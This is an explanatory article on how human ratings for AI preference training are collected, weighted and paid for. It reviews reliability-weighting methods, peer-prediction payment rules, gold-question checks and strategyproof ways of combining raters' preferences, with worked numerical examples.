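Both groups of researchers tested their methods offline, so they found a weakness in the ranking system rather than evidence that anyone had exploited it. The first group worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The developers were adding logins and further tests to block automated voting.

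Logins can give each voter a history, so a site can treat new or suspicious accounts differently from established ones. A reputation system can therefore defend against sabotage as well as cause strategic rating. It helps less if attackers can buy or build up accounts with good histories. The second study tested several defences and concluded that the site still needed stronger ones.

### The missing experiment

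None of the evidence from AI rating described here comes from a controlled study that varied what raters could gain or lose from their scores. Ho and colleagues did vary workers' bonuses at random, but those workers were proofreading and transcribing. Interviews with AI raters can't replace such a study, because people may not admit to guessing what reviewers want, and some may do it without noticing.

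A platform could test for strategic conformity by telling a random half of its raters that reviewers tend to prefer shorter answers, and the other half that reviewers tend to prefer longer ones. Within each half, agreement with reviewers would decide promotion for a random subset of raters and have no consequences for the rest. Everyone would then rate the same pairs of answers.

Suppose raters choose the shorter answer 55% of the time if they think reviewers like short answers, and 45% if they think reviewers like long ones, when nothing depends on agreeing with reviewers. The ten-point gap would show that people follow a suggestion even without a reward. If the gap grew to 30 points when promotion depended on agreement, the extra 20 points would be the effect of the score. Researchers could add pairs with a hidden factual error to test whether the score also made people read more carefully.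 They would need to tell participants afterwards that they had made up the reviewers' preferences, and keep the ratings out of any training data.

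## What does weighting raters by quality do to the data a model learns from?

Platforms usually base quality weights on how often each rater agrees with other people. This gives better labels when raters make mistakes independently, but when many raters share a mistake, it gives the most weight to the people making it. It can also remove most of a minority's influence when raters differ in their values, even if nobody has made a mistake.

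### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Many of these methods descend from one for medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates in patient records even when nobody knows the true answers. For comparisons between two AI answers, a simple version works as follows:

1. Guess which answer is better in each comparison, usually by majority vote.
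2. Calculate how often each rater agrees with these guesses, and treat that share, p, as the rater's accuracy.
3. Count the votes again, giving each rater a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The side with more weight becomes the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

A rater with an estimated accuracy of 50% gets a weight of 0, one with 60% gets 0.41, and one with 90% gets 2.20. A rater who is right 10% of the time gets −2.20, so their vote for answer A counts as evidence for answer B. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that these weights are the best possible if raters err independently and the platform knows their true accuracy, which Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate.

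The full method also keeps probabilities instead of firm guesses. If A has an estimated 60% chance of being better, a rater who chose A gets credit for 0.6 of a match. The method estimates separate error rates for each possible answer, so it can adjust for a rater who calls too many comparisons a tie.

### When weighting beats a majority

Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and four other raters are each right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote of the five is right 79% of the time. With ideal weights, the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other four raters' combined weight of 1.62, so the result always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time.

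The method has to identify the expert. On the first pass, the expert agrees with the majority 79% of the time and each of the others 70%. Those scores are too close to change any result, so a version that kept only firm guesses would stop there. A version that keeps probabilities gives close votes less weight, and its next pass scores the expert at 78% and the others at 66%. Further passes widen the gap until the expert can outvote the rest.

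*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on simulated raters who erred independently. The method's labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than those from a majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when there were no adversarial raters.

Weighting can also do worse than a majority vote when raters are good at different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case in which the method gives the most weight to workers who are experts on only one type of item, and so mislabels the other type. An AI project that gave a programmer the same weight for code and medical advice would run the same risk.

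All of this depends on raters making errors independently. If they do, two raters who agree more often than chance must both be responding to the right answer, so their agreement is evidence of accuracy. But raters can also agree because they share a habit, so *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels".

### Three raters who like long answers

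Suppose three raters always pick the longer of two answers, which is the better one 60% of the time. Two careful raters are each right 85% of the time, whichever answer is longer. The majority always follows length, so the three look perfect. The formula would give them infinite weight, which in practice means a very large one. Each careful rater agrees with the majority only

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57%

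of the time, and gets a weight of about 0.28. The second pass produces the same labels as the first, and the process stops. The labels are 60% right, although either careful rater alone would have been right 85% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels never sees a shorter answer win, so it learns to prefer length.

A simple majority would have produced the same labels. But the raw votes show a 3–2 split whenever both careful raters object, while the weighted method reports near certainty. The weighted method also makes the two careful raters look barely better than chance, which gives the platform a reason to dismiss them.

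If the careful raters were 57% accurate and erred independently, they would agree with each other about 51% of the time. In the data they agree 74.5% of the time, so the method's assumptions must be wrong. This mismatch doesn't show which group is right, but gold questions could. If length was no better a guide on the gold questions than elsewhere, the three would score 60% and the careful raters 85%. Weights based on those scores would make the labels about 88% right, using the same votes.

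The three raters could make the same error without being lazy or coordinating, if each guesses that reviewers like length. Strategic conformity therefore produces the kind of shared error that this method handles worst. If agreement also determines a rater's weight, conforming gives the rater more influence.

### How many independent opinions?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors can matter, using AI judges instead of people. Nine models from seven companies each answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and estimated the number of independent votes as

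k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.2 votes. For three raters who always follow length, the correlation is 1 and the formula gives one vote.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, far below the 94% that Kohli predicted for judges who erred independently. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse, at 70.7%. On two related datasets, its accuracy was within a percentage point of the majority's. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

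Human raters are probably more varied than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, though the estimate assumes that raters are interchangeable. The figure would be lower in a project where many raters secretly asked a chatbot, because their labels would include errors that the models share.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods assuming raters judge independently can keep making mistakes however many raters there are, even if each rater is better than chance. In the paper's example, the whole group sometimes shifts toward the wrong answer together, and the method treats this as overwhelming evidence. A method that also models which raters tend to vote together can avoid the error. *JABER* (2026) takes a related approach to checking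 existing labels. It treats agreement as a sign either that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements come in.

### Reliability weights in preference training

Developers can estimate reliability while they train a model, instead of cleaning the labels first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between raters can bias the estimated rewards. It describes giving each rater a "rationality" parameter, β. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers A becomes

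sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B)))

A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula. If A's reward is higher by 1, a β of 0.2 lowers the chance of choosing A from 73% to 55%, and a rater with a β of 0 chooses at random. But if the model requires β to be positive, someone who carefully and consistently prefers the opposite of what most people like will get a β near zero, as will people who don't read the answers.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested a fuller method called RGPO. It uses Dawid and Skene's approach to estimate each rater's reliability and label each comparison a win for A, a win for B or a tie. It then discards the ties and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. In one version of the formula, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split between equally reliable raters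 gets 0.51.

The researchers added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that doesn't train a reward model, and to two related methods, SimPO and IPO. In the first tests, they trained models on 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The table shows how often these models beat an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Starting model and training method | Without RGPO | With RGPO |
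|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IPO | 81.3% | 80.9% |

RGPO helped in four of the six cases, two of them by a statistically significant margin (Llama 3 with DPO and Qwen2.5 with SimPO). Results on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, were more consistently positive. When Huang and colleagues removed the reliability estimates but kept the extra weight for agreement, Llama 3 with DPO fell to 42.5% on Arena-Hard, so most of the benefit seems to come from the estimates.

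Some of that benefit may come from dropping difficult comparisons rather than from identifying good raters. RGPO classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an ordinary average. Simply removing the comparisons raters felt least sure about raised the same model's score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. If people with different values disagreed on some of the discarded comparisons, the model couldn't learn from that disagreement, and a benchmark win rate wouldn't show the loss.

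A second dataset provides weaker evidence about individual raters. It had no rater IDs, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The largest gain on this dataset was for Llama 3 with SimPO. RGPO raised its Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, which was still below the 36.9% the model had scored before any of this training.

Huang and colleagues also found that most raters with very low reliability scores in the first dataset had labelled only a few comparisons. A platform that chose raters by such scores could lose good newcomers before it had enough data to judge them.

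### The harm labels that flipped

Removing raters can also change safety labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

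Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they calculated an inconsistency ratio, which compares how much the person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. They removed every rater above the median. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful or not by majority, using 50 as the cutoff.

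Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the labels on 17 of 150 prompts, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed the labels on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 of 150, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine the two comparisons.

The raters who were left out were more permissive than the consistent half, whose ratings averaged 13.2 points higher. That figure is the difference between the two halves, although the paper's summary presents it as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Even a shift that small can change many labels, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a lot of borderline prompts. A model trained on the filtered labels would probably refuse more requests.

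Nobody has shown that the new labels were better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model, and the prompts have no correct ratings to check the labels against. Their measure can also penalize careful rating. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for support to a request for dangerous instructions. Someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 varies much more within the theme than someone who gives all five a 90. The filter would tend to keep the second rater, even though the first paid more attention to the differences between the prompts. This might also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

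The same paper contains better evidence of unreliable rating. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among the harm ratings, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Differences in values can't easily explain either case. Asking people to rate the same item twice is therefore a fairer test of reliability than checking whether they give similar ratings within a broad theme.

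### When disagreement isn't a mistake

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from errors or unclear instructions, and signal when it reflects people's beliefs and experiences. Li and colleagues found some signal of this kind in the harm ratings. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. These personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

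Agreement-based weights treat differences in preference the same way as mistakes. Suppose that seven of ten raters prefer blunt feedback and three prefer tactful feedback, and that everyone rates carefully. The three differ from the majority on 40% of all comparisons, so their estimated accuracy is 60% and each gets a weight of 0.41. If the other seven have an estimated accuracy of 95%, they get 2.94 each. On a comparison where the two groups disagree, the seven hold 94% of the total weight instead of 70%. If a reward model learns from the weighted votes, the gap between the two rewards grows from about 0.85 to 2.8, as it would if 94% of raters preferred blunt feedback.

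Equal weights wouldn't protect the three if the platform kept only the winning answer, because they would lose all of these votes anyway. Weighting harms minority views most when a developer trains on all the votes to preserve those views.

One alternative is to estimate reliability within groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of raters may have its own right answer, and estimates how often each person departs from their group's. In simulations where 20% of raters belonged to a minority, Dawid and Skene's method became less accurate about the minority's views as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered both groups' views fairly well with only five ratings per item. Its estimates of how careful each rater was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a descendant of Dawid and Skene's method.

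NUTMEG requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it needs much more data when a group is small. With 30% of raters in the minority, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy about the minority's views. With 10% in the minority, even 15 ratings per item weren't enough to match that. On real data, labels from NUTMEG improved predictions of how different groups judged politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think this may be because disagreement about offensiveness didn't follow the demographic groups they used.

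### Careless raters disagree too

Giving everyone equal weight also causes problems, because it lets people who never read the answers help decide the result. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked at two datasets in which earlier checks had identified spammers. Spammers made up 15% of the 123 people judging harmful language in one dataset, and 19% of the 207 MTurk workers in the other, the 2023 survey. A minority view held by 15% of people would be hard to tell from spam by its size alone.

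The researchers tested MACE and two other ways of scoring raters from their answers, and removed the lowest scorers first. On the harmful language data, MACE and a simple agreement score identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of raters. On the MTurk survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming nobody was a spammer. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answers further from those of the honest participants.

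The filters worked poorly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer randomly. If that answer is popular, an agreement filter may keep these spammers and remove honest people with unusual opinions. The earlier checks that labelled the spammers may also have made mistakes, but they used more information than the answers alone, such as attention checks.

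Low agreement is therefore a good reason to look at a rater more closely, but not to discount them automatically. The platform could ask the rater to repeat a few comparisons with the answers in reverse order. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will contradict themselves every time, while someone with a minority taste will mostly choose the same answers again. This test wouldn't catch the three raters who always pick the longer answer, because they are consistent. To catch them, the platform would need comparisons in which the longer answer contains a known error.

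## Can scoring and pay be designed so that honest rating is the best choice?

In theory, several payment rules make honesty the best choice for a rater who expects the others to be honest, even when nobody can check the answers. But raters can sometimes earn more if they all follow the same shortcut, and in the best-known experiment many players coordinated on uninformative answers. Checking some ratings against known answers avoids this problem, but only for questions whose answers are known.

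### Paying for a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction, which Kamar and Horvitz later adapted. The method treats each rater's report as a forecast of what another rater will report. In the paper's example, half of all products are good, and raters form a favourable impression of 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. The chance that the next rater's impression will be favourable is therefore 71% after a favourable impression and 54% after an unfavourable one. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report.

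A rater with an unfavourable impression faces this choice:

| Report | Score if the other rater is favourable (54% chance) | Score if the other rater is unfavourable (46% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Favourable | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

An honest report earns the most on average, although a favourable one is more likely to match another rater's. The platform can add a constant to make the payments positive, and scale up all the scores to make careful work worth the effort. Miller and colleagues preferred this to Slashdot's meta-moderation, which they thought only moved the problem of motivating honest ratings to the meta-moderators.

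The platform has to know the percentages in the example, which it could estimate from past ratings. If raters have different tastes, it also needs a model of each type of rater. A rater who knows something the platform's forecasts leave out, such as that colleagues like long answers, can predict colleagues' reports better than the platform can, and may misreport to get a better forecast. Miller and colleagues suggest asking about several qualities separately, so that raters have less hidden information to exploit.

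### Answers that are more common than predicted

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a scoring rule for questions of taste that doesn't require the platform to know any percentages. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

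The rule works because people tend to treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. Suppose that people who prefer answer B expect 40% of raters to choose it, while people who prefer A expect only 20% to choose B. Someone who prefers B then expects the average prediction for B to be 28% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%), well below the 40% they expect it to get. Someone who prefers A expects B to get 20% against an average prediction of 24%, so they think A will be the surprisingly common answer. Each person expects their own honest answer to score better, including people who know they are in the minority. (Prelec's formula uses logarithms and a geometric average, but the reasoning is the same.)

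The guarantee depends on a very large number of people answering each question, but an AI project collecting preference data may get only a few ratings per comparison. Raters also have to make an extra prediction each time, which takes longer.

Feedback on past results could also weaken the incentive. If everyone has learned that 20% of raters choose B, both groups will predict 20%. Neither answer will then be surprisingly common, so honest rating will no longer earn more than copying the majority.

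### Subtracting blind agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) avoids the extra prediction by comparing raters across several tasks. In the simplest version of its rule, a rater earns a point for agreeing with another rater on a task they share. The platform then compares the first rater's answer on a second task with the other rater's answer on a third, and subtracts a point if those match. The subtraction removes the agreement that would have happened even if neither rater had looked at the work.

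Suppose raters mark AI answers as sound (A) or faulty (B). As in the earlier example, 80% of the answers are sound and each rater's impression is right 70% of the time. Honest raters therefore say A 62% of the time and B 38% of the time. After an impression of B, the average effect of each report on the rater's score is:

- **Saying B:** an honest colleague says B about the same answer 44.7% of the time, and about a different answer 38% of the time. The difference is +0.067.
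- **Saying A:** the figures are 55.3% and 62%, so the difference is −0.067.

Honest rating is the better choice here, although a rule that rewarded matching the majority would have favored saying A. Always saying A earns an average of 0, even if everyone does it, because the points raters gain by agreeing on shared tasks equal the points they lose on the others.

If p is the share of sound answers and q is the accuracy of each impression, an honest rater earns an average of

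2(2q − 1)²p(1 − p)

per task. In the example this is 0.051, but it falls to 0.015 if 95% of the answers are sound. Small averages like these require high stakes. If reading an answer carefully takes a minute and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, a point must be worth about $5 to cover the effort. A rater could then gain or lose $5 on a single task, for an average of 25 cents.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their payment rule, careful, honest work is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. The result holds even when raters differ in ability and each task gets only a few ratings. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) describes a later rule with a stronger guarantee, that honesty is the best choice whatever the other raters do.

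Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof assumes that every task has a correct answer. On questions of taste, their rule can penalise an honest minority. In the example, a rater whose preferences were consistently the opposite of everyone else's would lose 0.051 points per task by reporting them.

### A shortcut that everyone can see

The proof also assumes that raters can learn about a task only by judging it. But people can see an essay's length or formatting at a glance, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

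Suppose half of the AI answers are long, and everyone marks only the long ones as sound, without reading them. Any two raters then agree on every answer they share but only half the time on different answers, so each earns 0.5 points per task, about ten times as much as honest raters. If length has nothing to do with quality, a rater who reads carefully while the others go by length earns an average of 0. Raters could settle into this habit without communicating.

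Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that for every rule that relies only on raters' reports and works without advance knowledge of how raters form their judgements, there are situations in which all raters do better by using the shortcut. A platform that suspects a particular shortcut could try to remove its reward, for example by calculating the subtraction only from answers of similar length. But raters might then settle on formatting or some other visible feature.

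### What people did in experiments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested how people respond to peer prediction. Groups of three or four MTurk workers played a game about Halloween. In each round, they visited one of two equally likely houses. One gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown. The clown couldn't check the reports, so he set the players' pay by comparing them.

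The researchers tried four payment rules and ran about 100 games of 20 or 30 rounds under each rule. They paid every player $1 plus a bonus equal to the average reward per round.

| Rule | Reward if everyone says the same thing | Average reward if everyone is honest | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.20 or $1.50 | $0.91 | About 46% | 5% |
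| 2 | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% | None |
| 4 | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

(The uninformative column shows the most common fixed pattern. Under the third rule, this was three players always saying one thing and the fourth always saying the other.)

The third and fourth rules discouraged players from all giving the same answer, but didn't make them honest. More than half of the players under the third rule answered almost at random. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents per round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout.

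Theorists have responded to uninformative answers by changing the payments. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a slight modification can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. The fourth Halloween rule tested this idea only partially. Under that rule, honesty paid more than everyone giving the same answer, but players averaged 57 cents, more than the 50 cents they would have earned if all had been honest.

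The comparison with flat pay has other weaknesses. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of this research, points out that honesty took no effort because the game showed players their sweet. Someone paid a flat rate to compare two long AI answers could save time by not reading them. The flat-pay players also couldn't see anyone else's claims, while the others saw a summary after each round, so some of the difference may have come from seeing that summary rather than from the payment rule. An AI platform can hide colleagues' ratings, which would make it harder for raters to coordinate by trial and error.

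The truth serum has had more encouraging results. *Trick or Treat* describes an anonymous survey by John and colleagues (2012) in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used the truth serum. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, without knowing that a third of the items were made up. The scores heavily penalised claiming to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But Frank, Cebrian and colleagues noted that earlier experiments had been small, even though the mathematics relies on large samples.

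The 2024 review covers more than 25 rules and finds limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. It also describes a trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasting in which every group of MTurk workers did worse on average than random guessing. A trial with results that poor provides little evidence about whether any payment rule improves competent work.

### Checking some answers instead

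Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose a simpler rule. The platform has a trusted person judge a random share of the tasks. It pays raters for agreeing with that person on those tasks and pays a fixed amount for the rest. A rater's pay then doesn't depend on what other raters do, so a rater gains nothing by joining them in a shortcut.

The minimum share of tasks to check is the cost of careful work divided by the extra pay it earns, on average, when a task is checked. Suppose reading carefully takes 25 cents' worth of a rater's time and raises the chance of matching the trusted person's rating from 60% to 85%. If a match pays $5, careful reading earns an average of $1.25 more on a checked task, so the platform must check at least 20% of tasks.

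Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed under any of the general-purpose rules they examined. If everyone else is using a shortcut, a rater who starts reading carefully loses the reward for agreeing with them, so the checks must make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading. The proof assumes that the platform wants honesty to be the most attractive option for the whole group, and that it doesn't mind how much it pays out. The second assumption suits grades or points better than wages.

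Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks because they thought a platform could never afford enough of them for a large project. The two papers don't entirely contradict each other, because checks can be both necessary and very expensive. An AI developer might be able to afford them for questions with clear answers. For questions of taste, raters could just start imitating the trusted person's opinion instead.

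### When the average isn't enough

Most of these rules guarantee only that honesty earns more on average, but AI platforms often use scores to decide who keeps the work. In Miller's example, an honest unfavourable report scores either −0.62 or −0.78. If a platform required a score above −0.6, a rater with an unfavourable opinion would always fail by reporting it honestly, but would pass 54% of the time by falsely giving a favourable report.

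Scoring people over many tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Over 100 tasks in the multi-task example, an honest rater earns about 5 points on average, but chance typically shifts the total by about 7, so an honest rater would have roughly a 23% chance of finishing below zero. If everyone blindly said A, nobody would finish below zero. A platform that removed people with negative totals would therefore give its raters a reason to blindly say A.

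*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) proposes a higher standard, intended for uses such as AI preference data. Whatever score cutoff the platform chooses, honesty should give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. The researchers found that no existing rule naturally met this standard without strong assumptions. Their new rule, enforced agreement, meets it for questions with two possible answers.

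A platform also needs scores that reflect the quality of a rater's work. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that a rule's incentive properties alone don't show whether it suits a particular use. A rule could make honesty the best choice on average but still be too noisy to identify the raters a platform should promote.

### A bonus for passing gold questions

Liu and colleagues base their bonus contract on a rater's answers to n gold questions, not on other raters' reports. Raters who know about the test will take only as much care as they need to pass it. Suppose a rater always answers correctly when careful, guesses between two options when careless, and needs 80% correct on the gold questions to earn the bonus. Being careful on 60% of tasks will produce 80% correct answers on average. With 10 gold questions, the rater has to be careful on 80% of tasks to have a 93%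 chance of passing. With 100 questions, being careful on 70% of tasks gives the same chance, and with 1,000 questions about 64% is enough. Adding gold questions therefore lets raters work closer to the cutoff safely, so an employer who wants more care has to set a higher cutoff.

This makes extra gold questions less useful than they would be in an ordinary statistical test. With n gold questions, the employer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 to 400 questions reduces it by slightly more than half. If pay rises steadily with measured quality instead, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same change reduces it by three-quarters. But paying this way gives the employer less precise control over how much effort raters choose.

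Gold questions need nearly certain answers, because careful people who are split 50–50 look the same as people who guess. To find clear questions that also look like ordinary tasks, Liu and colleagues pick the comparisons where an existing reward model is most confident. Among the 10% of comparisons where the model was most confident, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

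This method is cheap, but a reward model can be confident for the wrong reason. If it was trained on ratings from people who liked long answers, some of the gold questions could reward raters for the same preference. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected questions.

To test their gold questions, Liu and colleagues asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two AI answers in nine comparisons. Two were gold questions. Half of the participants saw gold questions that looked like ordinary tasks, while the rest saw ones that included an instruction to pick a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by answering both gold questions correctly. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers.

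| Type of gold question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people which answer to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions seem to separate careful raters from careless ones somewhat better. But the two gaps differ by only four points, which could easily be chance with 45 people in each group and seven comparisons per person. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Testing that would require another group with the same questions and no bonus for passing.

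### Experts or repeated questions

In the companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues analyse how many answers an employer must inspect when using expert checks or self-consistency checks, and show that self-consistency checks can be the better choice.

Suppose one rater is always careful, while another is careful half the time and guesses the rest of the time. Suppose also that two careful people agree on 73% of comparisons, which is about the rate among OpenAI's researchers. An expert will agree with the careful rater 73% of the time and with the half-careful one 61.5% of the time. The employer would need about 180 expert checks per rater to tell them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

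Suppose the employer asks each rater some questions twice. If the careful rater gives the same answer both times on 90% of them, the half-careful rater will do so on only 60%, so about 20 repeated questions are enough to tell them apart. Repeating a question also takes only one more ordinary rating, while an expert check takes an expert's time.

Consistency on repeated items is safer as a warning sign than as a basis for pay, because a bonus for it would encourage habits such as always picking the longer answer. Raters could also remember their earlier answers, so the platform should leave enough time between repeats.

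### What each method needs

| Method | What the platform needs | Suitable for questions of taste? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Accurate statistics on how raters judge | Only with a model of different tastes | Shared shortcuts, and raters who know more than the platform |
| Truth serum | Many answers to each question, plus a prediction from each rater | Yes | Impractical with only a few raters per comparison |
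| Multi-task rule | Many similar tasks, some of them shared | Poorly, because it can penalise minorities | Shared shortcuts |
| Random checks or a gold-question bonus | Trusted judges or known answers | No, unless the aim is to match the judge's taste | Cost, and raters who recognise gold questions |
| Self-consistency | Some repeated questions | Yes | Raters who consistently use a shortcut |

For factual ratings, random checks have the strongest case, because raters can't defeat them by agreeing with each other. For ratings of taste, repeated questions can at least identify some careless raters without penalising unusual preferences. Neither method protects much against raters who consistently misreport their tastes, which takes no more effort than reporting them honestly.

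Raters also have to believe that honest rating is their best choice. Miller and colleagues warn that an honest rater will sometimes lose points by chance and may blame honesty for the loss. They suggest inviting outside experts or auditors to vouch for the system, since few raters will check the mathematics. That may not be enough to persuade raters who have had good work marked down for unclear reasons.

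## Can ratings be combined so that misreporting gains nothing?

Some raters care more about what the model learns than about their score. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour their politics, employer or taste in prose has a reason to misreport whenever a false rating would move the model further in that direction than an honest one. Reputation still matters to such a rater if the platform gives people with good records more influence, because the rater can build up a good record and later risk it to sway the model.

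A platform can respond by changing how it combines ratings. A rule for combining them is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting. Without restrictions on what raters may want, every strategyproof rule can produce a much worse model than honest ratings could have, so practical proposals only limit how much a rater can gain or how much damage they can do.

### How exaggeration pays

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters who each compare n pairs of answers. Every answer has measurable features, such as detail or warmth, and each rater puts a fixed weight on each feature. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across raters, but raters may choose answers as if they had weights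 other than their own.

Raters who can only choose between two answers can still exaggerate their preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone whose rewards for two answers differ by 0.5 picks the one they prefer 62% of the time. If they always pick it in comparisons like this, their preference will appear much stronger than it is.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a simple example in which a rater gains by misreporting. Suppose Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1, and the developer can train the model to write in one of two styles.

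| Style | Detail | Warmth | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dry | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Ben both rate honestly, the developer chooses the balanced style. If Ana instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the balanced style appears worth nothing to her. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, and the dry style wins with 0.75. Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

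Other ways of combining preferences have the same weakness. MaxMin-RLHF chooses whatever is best for the worst-off rater, and Ana's lie still works if Ben puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite work showing that ordinary RLHF behaves much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on each ballot. Voters in a Borda count can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. An AI rater could do the same by voting against a good rival answer whenever it appears beside a bad one.

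### One rater against ten

The damage from a lie can be far larger than the liar's gain. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, while Ana cares only about jokes, with a weight of 1. One style scores 0.990 on accuracy and 0 on jokes. The other scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on jokes and 0.995 on emoji, which nobody cares about.

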